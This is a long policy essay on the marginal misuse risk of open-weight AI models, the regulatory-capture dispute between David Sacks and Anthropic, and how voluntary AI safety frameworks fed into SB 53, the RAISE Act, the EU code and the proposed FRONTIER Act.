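Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as the amount by which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. They propose working it out separately for each kind of misuse, in six steps:

1. Describe the attackers, their resources and their method.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
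3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied this scheme to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six hadn't shown that open models made things worse, though that doesn't mean they were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also leave out scenarios in which AI takes over. The unknown dangers are a real gap. In *AI #197*, written after this week's official warnings about encryption, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody had considered, and that some could have terrifying consequences if closed American models didn't have a large lead.

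### A tool that finds software flaws

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low. Attackers already had tools for it, and defenders could run the same tools on their own software. Closed models offered little extra protection, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. But a defender has to deal with every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that works.

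Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker working by hand has a 5% chance of finding each one, and an AI tool has a 90% chance of finding each one on each run.

| Who has the tool | Chance that the attacker finds a way in |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% |
| Only the attacker | Almost 100% |
| Both, and the defender runs it once and repairs what it finds before the attacker starts | 61% |
| Both, and the defender runs it three times first | 0.9% |

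These figures depend on each search being independent. If the tool tends to miss the same flaws every time, a defender who uses it first does even better against an attacker with the same tool, but may do badly against one with a stronger tool.

Whether release helps or hurts in this example depends on how thoroughly defenders search beforehand. If the developer gives them the tool early, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and publishes it later, the program could end up much safer than if the tool had never existed. Software that nobody maintains would stay in the second row, no matter how long the developer waited to publish.

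The 2024 judgment also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. These assumptions are now less secure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his views in late October after a rush of critical flaws known as "Black October". He took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working. That's a fair reading, since people can repair a disclosed flaw, but attackers read the disclosures too. The surge also doesn't show that open models, rather than closed ones, were responsible.

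### A pathogen that takes years to counter

Amodei's main example is a model that helps someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, when defending against it would take years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020. American regulators authorised it that December, and it took until late 2021 for half the world's people to get a first dose. Designing the vaccine faster with AI could have saved very little of that time, because nearly all of it went on testing, manufacture and delivery.

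For a rough comparison, suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that would kill 2 million people before a vaccine was ready. Suppose also that a new model would help vaccine researchers enough to halve the deaths but, if it were open, would make an attack five times as likely.

| Release | Chance of an attack each year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
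| No model | 0.1% | 2 million | 2,000 |
| Closed model, with filters that stop attackers | 0.1% | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Open model | 0.5% | 1 million | 5,000 |

Open release adds 3,000 expected deaths a year compared with having no model, and 4,000 compared with closed release. The second comparison is the relevant one for a company deciding how to release a model it has already trained. Under closed release, vaccine researchers can benefit from the model without attackers having it too, but volunteers who maintain small software projects may never get into the developer's trusted programme.

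However, the fivefold increase is hypothetical, and the conclusion depends on it. If attackers gained nothing from the model, open release would do as well as the closed model with its filters. The largest laboratory trial found no visible benefit for novices. The asymmetry Amodei describes is therefore a forecast about more capable models, and he presents it as a worry rather than a finding.

Alexander fears superintelligence but would let open models continue for now. He notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero, and argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects governments to panic and ban open models after the first small attack. He admits that attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so a small attack may not come before large ones become possible.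 If someone tried an attack every five years on average, and AI took two years to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand, there would be only about a one in three chance of any attempt in between. But he thinks AI will also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking will alarm governments first. Even then, a ban would stop only later models, and would fail if people had already downloaded one good enough for a large attack.

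### When a comparable open model already exists

If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, publishing another adds almost nothing to the risk. But models with the same overall scores may not be equally dangerous. The new one might be better at biology, run on cheaper hardware or be easier to retrain.

American companies currently have little influence over this baseline. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture given at Harvard, lists nine key releases from January 2025 to July 2026, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss is American. An American company that withholds a model no better than those its rivals have released gives up the benefits of release and prevents hardly any harm.

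The most capable closed models, however, have no public equivalent. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Suppose attackers would do $1 billion of damage a month with a certain model. Publishing it six months before an equal rival would cause $6 billion of damage, while publishing it the day after the rival would add almost none. Withholding it therefore gives defenders about six months, which is enough time to repair a lot of software but not to develop a vaccine and deliver it to the world.

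Sexual images made without the subject's consent are the clearest case of harm from open models so far. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk here even in 2024, because people could adapt an open model to make images of a specific person. Once someone shared the adapted model, non-experts found it much easier to use than older tools such as Photoshop. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, discusses images of child sexual abuse in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. He cites the Internet Watch Foundation as reporting that people who make these images prefer open models because they run offline, where there is little chance of detection.

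This is awkward for the signatories of the July letter, who want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". By the time the harm was demonstrated, the models were on too many devices for anyone to withdraw them. Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against models specially adapted for such images, and against the spread of the images themselves. Those measures are sensible, but they became necessary because it was too late to withhold the models. Waiting for proof would have the same drawback in biology, where the harm would be far greater.

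### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares Howard's fear of concentrated power and Amodei's fear of dangerous capabilities. He calls his position d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority.

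Buterin objects to e/acc because a world in which attack is easy is always at risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent control as a protector. He also objects to central control, because the centre may be the source of the danger. He thinks militaries are the most likely to be responsible if superintelligence leads to disaster, and safety laws usually exempt them. His objection to slowing technology down is that it forfeits the benefits and rewards whoever cheats.

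Buterin's examples from biology partly answer Amodei. Air filters, ventilation and tests of indoor air can work against a virus that nobody has seen before. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If better air halved that to 1.5, and staying home after a positive test cut it by another 40%, it would fall to 0.9 and the outbreak would shrink without a vaccine. But somebody has to install the equipment in millions of buildings before the attack. Buterin writes that the most compelling criticism he received was that superintelligence might arrive in six years, while this kind of work could take decades.

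He responded with two proposals. The first is legal liability, which might extend to the owners of equipment that an AI system hacks, so that they have a reason to secure it. The second, if liability proved insufficient, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would run only with weekly approval from three international bodies, which would have to approve all of it or none and so couldn't favour an ally. Although he advocates acceleration, he is prepared to support a means of pausing AI that goes far beyond anything in the companies' frameworks.

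In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin defends open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, and criticises the plan of letting well-meaning companies race ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his worry that several companies would each follow that plan and come to see the others as threats. It also describes his idea of splitting a model's weights between jurisdictions, so that no single organisation holds them all. Splitting the weights would limit the companies' power without giving every attacker a copy, though the public would still depend on whoever held the pieces.

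d/acc requires someone to distinguish defensive from offensive technology. This is easy for an air filter but hard for a general-purpose model, which attackers and defenders can both use to find flaws. Publishing a model with its virology module deleted, as the GRAM method would allow, fits Buterin's principle better than publishing everything or nothing.

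## The charge of regulatory capture

Many accelerationists suspect that the AI companies calling for caution want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. This suspicion is plausible for some proposals, such as a testing body that the industry helps to run, but it fits poorly with the state laws passed so far, which exempt nearly every small company.

### How a company can profit from a rule

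The economist Bruce Yandle came across something like regulatory capture after 1976, when he joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He had expected to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew it, and businesses sometimes feared he would remove the costly rules they faced.

Yandle's article *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal drink while their legal competitors are shut.

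Andreessen applied Yandle's idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in his June 2023 essay. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could be catastrophic, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. According to Reason's summary, a later article by Yandle also presents AI regulation as a "Baptists and bootleggers" problem.

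A company can also profit from a rule without sincere allies if the rule hurts its rivals more than it hurts the company. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs," also in 1983. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $10 million. If the small company closes and its customers bring the large one $5 million in extra profit, the rule leaves the large company $3 million better off.

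For either story to explain a company's support for a rule, three things have to be true:

- The company gains more from the rule than it pays.
- Smaller rivals bear more of the cost, relative to their size.
- The company can influence the content of the rule.

A voluntary safety framework does not meet the second condition, because it places no burden on the company's rivals. The charge can apply to a framework only if the company hopes to turn it into law.

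### The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic

When Sacks accused Anthropic of a capture strategy in October 2025, he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a venture capitalist, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm had invested in it. Amodei complained of "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies. He argued that harming start-ups made no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. This argument is reasonable for start-ups that build on Claude, but weaker for those that want to replace it.

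Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge after Anthropic reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state had used Claude. According to Fortune, he told a senator who had expressed alarm, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought the real target was open-source models, which Meta was publishing at the time.

The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

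Amodei answered in a post on X. He said that whether regulation concentrates power depends on the regulation, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or training costs, or covered only the most advanced models. Amodei also argued that fair institutions can spread power more widely, as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do.

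Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor vehicle departments that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He expected AI models to face similar waits for testing and approval. According to Sacks, Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while Sacks himself thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but he thinks the public is still better off having the rules. The comparison shows that competition can survive regulation. But Sacks was objecting to a requirement that each new model be approved, and restaurants don't need official approval for each new dish.

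Requiring approval before release could favour large companies even if it cost nothing. A company with several models on sale can wait three months for permission to release another, while a start-up with one product might run out of money. An exemption for small developers would solve this as long as it covered those with very capable models, but a safety regulator would be most reluctant to exempt them.

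The Code reproduces a part of the post in which Amodei supported testing frontier models before release, and open-weight models as they approach the frontier. He also liked a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for a body resembling FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA and hold some of its board seats, although a federal agency supervises it. A similar body for AI could give the leading developers a say in the rules their competitors must follow. This proposal gives critics better reason to worry about capture than anything else Anthropic has supported.

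### Whom the state laws cover

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same two size thresholds. A company meets the first if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the second if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Developer | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Has trained no model above 10^26 operations | Nothing |
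| Has trained one, with revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new model, report serious safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Has trained one, with revenue above $500 million | All of this, and also publish and follow a safety framework and report on its risk assessments |

The text of the Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* found that only three models met the law's thresholds when the governor signed it.

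Both states narrowed their laws before settling on these tests. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, in response to opponents. New York had defined large developers by computing power but later adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A large company trying to burden its smaller rivals would have wanted the opposite changes.

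The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also makes large developers pay the running costs of the office that supervises them. Smaller developers pay no share, and the law exempts academic research at the state's universities.

### What compliance might cost

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, had leading AI models read an earlier draft of the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours of work a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

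At an assumed $150 an hour, the highest of these figures comes to about $420,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. For a company with revenue of $5 million, it would be about 8%, which is why the exemption matters.

The estimate is rough. The AI models' answers for later years differ by a factor of almost six, and the draft required outside audits that the final law doesn't. Rinehart had used the same method in an analysis for the think tank AEI, where he warned that estimates of compliance costs are "notoriously unreliable". Counting staff hours also leaves out the most expensive part of safety work, such as the extra computing OpenAI uses to monitor its models. But OpenAI chose to do that monitoring, and the state laws let each company set its own safeguards.

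### How the burden could spread

Small companies could still become subject to these laws as computing gets cheaper. A training run of 10^26 operations cost in the high tens of millions of dollars in 2025. If computing became 30% cheaper each year, an $80 million run would cost about $19 million four years later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its more cautious scenario projected 61 by 2030, and its most aggressive scenario projected 528.

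A start-up that crossed the computing threshold would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million. But legislators could change these thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027. Its recommendations must keep the heavier duties for "well-resourced" developers, but the legislature also noted that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed" if they do. Critics who expect the rules to spread can quote that passage, although the legislature would have good reason to act on such a danger.

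A small company could also face the heavier duties because of its owners. The law firm Steptoe warns that affiliates could include major investors, whose revenue would count towards the $500 million. But the laws define an affiliate by control, so an ordinary minority investment shouldn't be enough. Start-ups that adapt someone else's large model also seem to avoid these duties, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required computing power.

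Costs could also reach small companies indirectly, through their customers and suppliers. Secure Privacy, a compliance firm, expects the Californian law to change what businesses ask their AI model suppliers. A bank might ask every supplier for a safety framework, including those the law exempts. This would be a real burden, but the bank could drop the requirement if it lost good suppliers.

Cloud providers could pass on obligations in a similar way, by demanding information from every customer that trains a large model. The current state laws don't require this, because they bind only developers. CSIS notes that SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would also have imposed duties on providers of computing power. Capture is therefore a better objection to some failed bills than to the laws that passed.

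### Whether the companies act like bootleggers

If the state laws protected the largest AI companies, one would expect those companies to have campaigned for them, but Anthropic was the only major developer to back SB 53, according to Nolan. OpenAI and Meta gave it what the United States Studies Centre calls "soft support", and industry lobby groups opposed it. The California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In Yandle's terms, these groups are closer to the Baptists, who support a regulation on moral grounds, than to the bootleggers, who profit from it.

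Anthropic could still have gained from a law requiring safety frameworks. It already had one, so complying would cost it little, while a large rival with weaker practices might have to hire staff and run more tests. That would be a case of raising rivals' costs, but those rivals would be companies such as xAI and Meta, not the start-ups that Sacks described as the victims.

Capture is an even weaker explanation for why people want to pause AI development. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who has often criticised regulators for excessive caution, thinks it doesn't explain support for a pause. Yandle's bootlegger wants the bars closed because he can go on selling, but an AI company under a general pause would also have to stop developing its own new models.

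A leading company might still benefit if a pause stopped everyone else from catching up. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on how it works. A company with a six-month lead would keep it if all developers had to stop for three months, but the lead would shrink to three months if only that company had to stop. Amodei says he wants rules that help smaller competitors, so critics should look at whether his proposals would let them catch up.

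Many people who worry about AI have no company to protect. Alexander points out that Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology. This is strong evidence that he didn't invent the fear to sell Claude. But it doesn't show that every rule he now favours is fair to competitors, since people can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits them.

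### The critics' own interests

The accusers have money at stake too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI start-ups, including the open-model developer Mistral, and would lose money if rules made them less valuable. But it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, which would benefit from any rule that entrenched the largest developers. The firm's financial interest in this dispute is therefore less obvious than either side usually suggests.

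Nvidia has a simpler interest, since it loses chip sales if governments limit training or tighten the export controls that Amodei supports. It has also agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but selling chips is its main business.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments while working in the White House, at least 449 of them in companies with some connection to AI. Sacks rejected the report's suggestion that he was using his position to enrich himself, and he had received official ethics waivers. Still, he met the third condition for capture, influence over the rules, more clearly than anyone at Anthropic did.

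The critics have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Leicht's *Failing the Future* argues that the attacks raised Bores's profile and brought him donations. Leicht wants accelerationists to support moderate regulation instead, partly because he expects a much harsher public backlash if they don't.

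Brockman's donation counts against the capture theory. If the RAISE Act protected OpenAI from smaller rivals, Brockman, as OpenAI's president, would have had a financial reason to support Bores. He may have opposed the law on principle, or expected it to lead to stricter ones, but he evidently didn't think it would benefit his company.

Supporters of AI safeguards have spent money as well. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour such safeguards, and Leicht expected employees of AI companies to spend much more once the companies went public. Johnston accepts that many groups warning about AI are well funded and deserve scepticism. But he found accounts with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and the White House among the most active critics of AI safety this September, and concluded that the accusation "fits the accusers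 just as much as it fits their targets". Some of the other active critics had no known connection to the industry.

### What a motive can and can't show

In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported a law that gave the government power to regulate tobacco. Its rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because restrictions on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. They may well have been right about the company's motive, but cigarettes still caused cancer, and neither point settled whether the law was good for public health.

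A developer's motive affects how much weight its word deserves. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer then announces that it is. If the developer would say so 90% of the time when the model was dangerous and 30% of the time when it wasn't, your estimate should rise to about 43%. If it would say so either way, because fear is good for business, your estimate should stay at 20%. In that case, the motive is a reason to ignore the announcement, but not to lower your estimate.

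The same reasoning applies to Andreessen's assurances that AI is safe and to Nvidia's arguments for open models. It also suggests looking instead for evidence from people who would gain little from a particular answer, such as the testers at the UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell AI models.

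## From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

Some critics oppose even well-intentioned voluntary frameworks because they expect legislatures to turn them into something like a licensing system that holds back the whole industry. They are right that the frameworks' designers wanted regulation and that legislators have copied much of their work. But none of the resulting laws requires a company to get permission to release a model, and the frameworks may also have helped legislators accept weaker rules.

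### The stepping-stone argument

A government can choose among five arrangements, each more demanding than the last:

1. Voluntary framework: the company decides whether to have one, and can ignore or withdraw it.
2. Duty to publish: the company must tell the public what its policy is, but the law doesn't make it follow the policy.
3. Duty to follow: the government can penalise a company for breaking its own rules, though the company still writes them.
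4. Mandatory outside audit: someone independent checks the company. The auditor may ask only whether the company kept its promises, or also whether the promises were good enough.
5. Licensing: the company can't develop or release a model until the government agrees.

According to the stepping-stone argument, people should resist voluntary frameworks as well as licensing, because licensing would do serious harm and the frameworks make each later arrangement, including licensing, more likely.

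The legal scholar Eugene Volokh described in 2003 how a harmless step can eventually lead to a harmful one. Two of his mechanisms apply here. A step can make the next one easier, and it can change what people regard as normal. A published framework saves legislators some of the work of drafting a law, and a profession of AI auditors would save a licensing agency from having to find inspectors.

Still, the possibility of licensing is not enough to support the argument. Suppose licensing would cost society $100 billion, and frameworks raise its probability from 10% to 12%. The frameworks then add $2 billion in expected harm, so they are worth having if they prevent more than $2 billion in other harm. If they raised the probability to 40%, they would have to prevent more than $30 billion. Critics therefore have to show that frameworks make licensing much more likely or do very little good in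 the meantime.

### What the designers wanted

The designers wanted most or all of the later steps. METR treated frameworks as practice for audits and law, and wrote in 2023 that rules based on testing should eventually include international enforcement. It hoped that people who had run a company's framework would be valuable hires for whoever wrote the regulations. It thought outsiders would probably want higher standards, so it didn't expect governments simply to copy the companies.

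Paul Christiano, who did much of the thinking behind METR's version, was blunter. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about frameworks if he thought they made regulation harder. He expected them to inform regulators about existing practice, offer a path for gradual improvement, and legitimise the idea that AI development may need serious precautions. Volokh described much the same mechanisms, but Christiano counts them as benefits. He added that he was no expert on policy, and that he had mostly promoted frameworks where the likely alternative was less action.

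People who wanted strict regulation had the opposite worry, that voluntary frameworks would make it less likely. METR edited its page in October 2023 after readers feared it would make frameworks look like a good substitute for regulation. A commenter on Christiano's essay complained that frameworks create a perception of safety and distract from stronger policies.

Anthropic has also been open about its aims. Its safety policy recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out a path that starts with transparency and independent evaluation and leads to government authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Many accelerationists would not go that far, but such authority isn't necessarily licensing, because a government could stop dangerous releases without requiring developers to get permission for the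 rest.

The best-known licensing proposals originated separately from developers' safety frameworks and came before the first of them, which Anthropic published in September 2023. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek et al., 2023) proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce them, with licences as one possibility. Howard was responding to this proposal when he warned about concentrated power.

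Altman later changed his mind about licensing. In May 2025, when OpenAI and most of its rivals had frameworks, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The change of administration and OpenAI's commercial interests may explain this better than the frameworks do. But his earlier support for licensing evidently didn't come from the frameworks, and OpenAI's adoption of one didn't stop him from abandoning it.

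### The states and the European Union

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further than anything the state has enacted since. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The developer would have judged that risk itself and been accountable for the judgment afterwards, so the bill reached the fourth arrangement but not the fifth.

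Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly for a reason nearly opposite to the accelerationist objection. He warned, in a passage CSIS quotes, that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, stops at the third arrangement. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to stop requiring protection against sophisticated insiders would probably have been lawful under SB 53.

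New York's RAISE Act ended up much like California's SB 53. An earlier version required outside audits and barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but legislators removed both provisions before the governor signed it in December 2025. California had also dropped an audit requirement from SB 53. Illinois kept one in its SB 315 in 2026, the clearest case of a state moving to stricter legal duties.

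The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it promise to write and follow a safety framework. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find qualified people. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it still has to show that it obeys the Act. The code therefore falls between the third and fourth arrangements, though its legal force comes from the Act.

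### Congress and the state laws

Opponents of the state laws have tried to get Congress to override them. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, the House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to bar states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that November through a defence bill, but failed.

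The White House, with Sacks as its AI czar, objected even to a duty to publish, which is a much weaker requirement than licensing. A leaked draft of an executive order, described in the forum post *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, dismissed SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe. The order the president signed in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

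LawAI predicted that an override would need Democratic votes in the Senate and so would have to come with real federal rules. That prediction has held up so far. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws on AI development. The draft also extended the audit requirement that had set Illinois apart, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good.

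Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as a separate bill in July. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats two groups of companies differently:

- Large developers must publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements. An outside auditor checks every year whether they followed it.
- The largest must also hire a verifier, licensed by the government, to judge at least every six months whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

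The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The bill would license the people who check the companies, but it would not license the models themselves.

Anthropic told Congress in June not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law to replace them, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. In October, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating, and safety advocates were furious at how weak it was. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.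 The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. The bill would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

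The draft fits poorly with the stepping-stone argument because the company that published the first framework had a chance to write the law it wanted, and its version would make stopping a single model very difficult. A critic can answer that the bill still requires audits and creates a federal power to block models, and that legislators could strengthen both later.

| Measure | How far it goes | Outcome |
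|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Outside audit, and a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Vetoed |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Duty to follow, with outside evaluation in many cases | In use, but companies may decline to sign |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Duty to follow | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Duty to follow | Law |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Outside audit | Law |
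| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Outside audit, and emergency orders to suspend a model | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Outside audit, and court orders to block a model | Under revision |

### What legislators copied

METR's 2023 list of what a good framework contains matches the FRONTIER Act closely.

| METR's component | Duty in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Limits: which abilities would make it unsafe to continue | State the risk thresholds the company uses |
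| Evaluation: how to catch early warning signs | Explain how it tests each model against them |
| Protections: what the company needs to contain the risk | Explain how it secures unpublished weights and has outsiders assess its other safeguards |
| Response: willingness to pause if protections fall behind | Explain how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally |
| Accountability: ways for outsiders to check | Pay for a yearly audit and publish reasons for major changes |

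The bill's main omission is a requirement to pause, the commitment that accelerationists most dislike. METR wanted companies to stop improving a model's capabilities if they couldn't protect it, but the bill only requires them to explain how they decide whether to stop.

The FRONTIER Act's instruction to write, follow and publish a framework comes word for word from California's SB 53. Anthropic had also tried to influence such laws directly by proposing a transparency law to legislators in 2025. Other duties, such as reporting incidents to the government, don't come from METR's list. According to CSIS, most of the state bills took their computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order.

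CSIS doubts that influence ran only from the voluntary frameworks to the laws. Between 2023 and 2025, many of the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on the state bills, the European code and the voluntary commitments, and CSIS describes the result as "coevolution". If so, similar wording doesn't prove that the frameworks caused the laws, because the same people might have written similar laws without them.

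### Template or substitute

Frameworks can also make stricter rules less likely, because a company that already has a framework can tell legislators there is nothing left to fix. The American video game industry did something similar in 1994. Senators were threatening to pass a bill that would have the government oversee age ratings, so the industry set up its own ratings board, and Congress dropped the bill.

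In auditing, by contrast, a private requirement soon became law. In January 1933 the New York Stock Exchange announced that companies applying to list their shares would need independent audits, and in May Congress made audited accounts compulsory for most new public share offerings. Critics who see voluntary frameworks as a stepping stone to stricter regulation could cite this case, but the progression ended there. More than ninety years later, the federal regulator still doesn't decide whether a company's shares are a good investment.

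For AI, the evidence up to the end of 2025 favours substitution, at least for the stricter arrangements. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards California's light version once it was settled. Hashim fears that Anthropic's draft would have the same effect on Congress, by overriding the states and leaving new legislation as the only route to stronger rules.

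Evidence from 2026 suggests the opposite. Illinois has required audits, Virginia and Connecticut have adopted versions of independent verification, and a bipartisan federal bill would go further. But most leading developers had frameworks both when New York dropped its audit requirement and when Illinois kept one, so the frameworks alone can't explain the difference. Between those two decisions, Anthropic announced that Mythos could find thousands of software flaws, which seems a likelier reason for the change.

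The Mythos case suggests another way for voluntary testing to lead to government control. Anthropic tested the model and published what it could do, which alarmed the White House, and the White House began to intervene in particular releases. Testing has a real drawback if publishing accurate results leads a government to overreact. But without the tests, officials might have learned what the model could do from an attack, and they would hardly have reacted more calmly to that.

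Governments can also introduce licensing without relying on companies' safety frameworks. Since August 2023, China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, though several leading Chinese developers still haven't published a framework. The Chinese government was largely concerned with political content, so the case is weak evidence of what an American legislature would do, but it shows that declining to write a framework doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid licensing.

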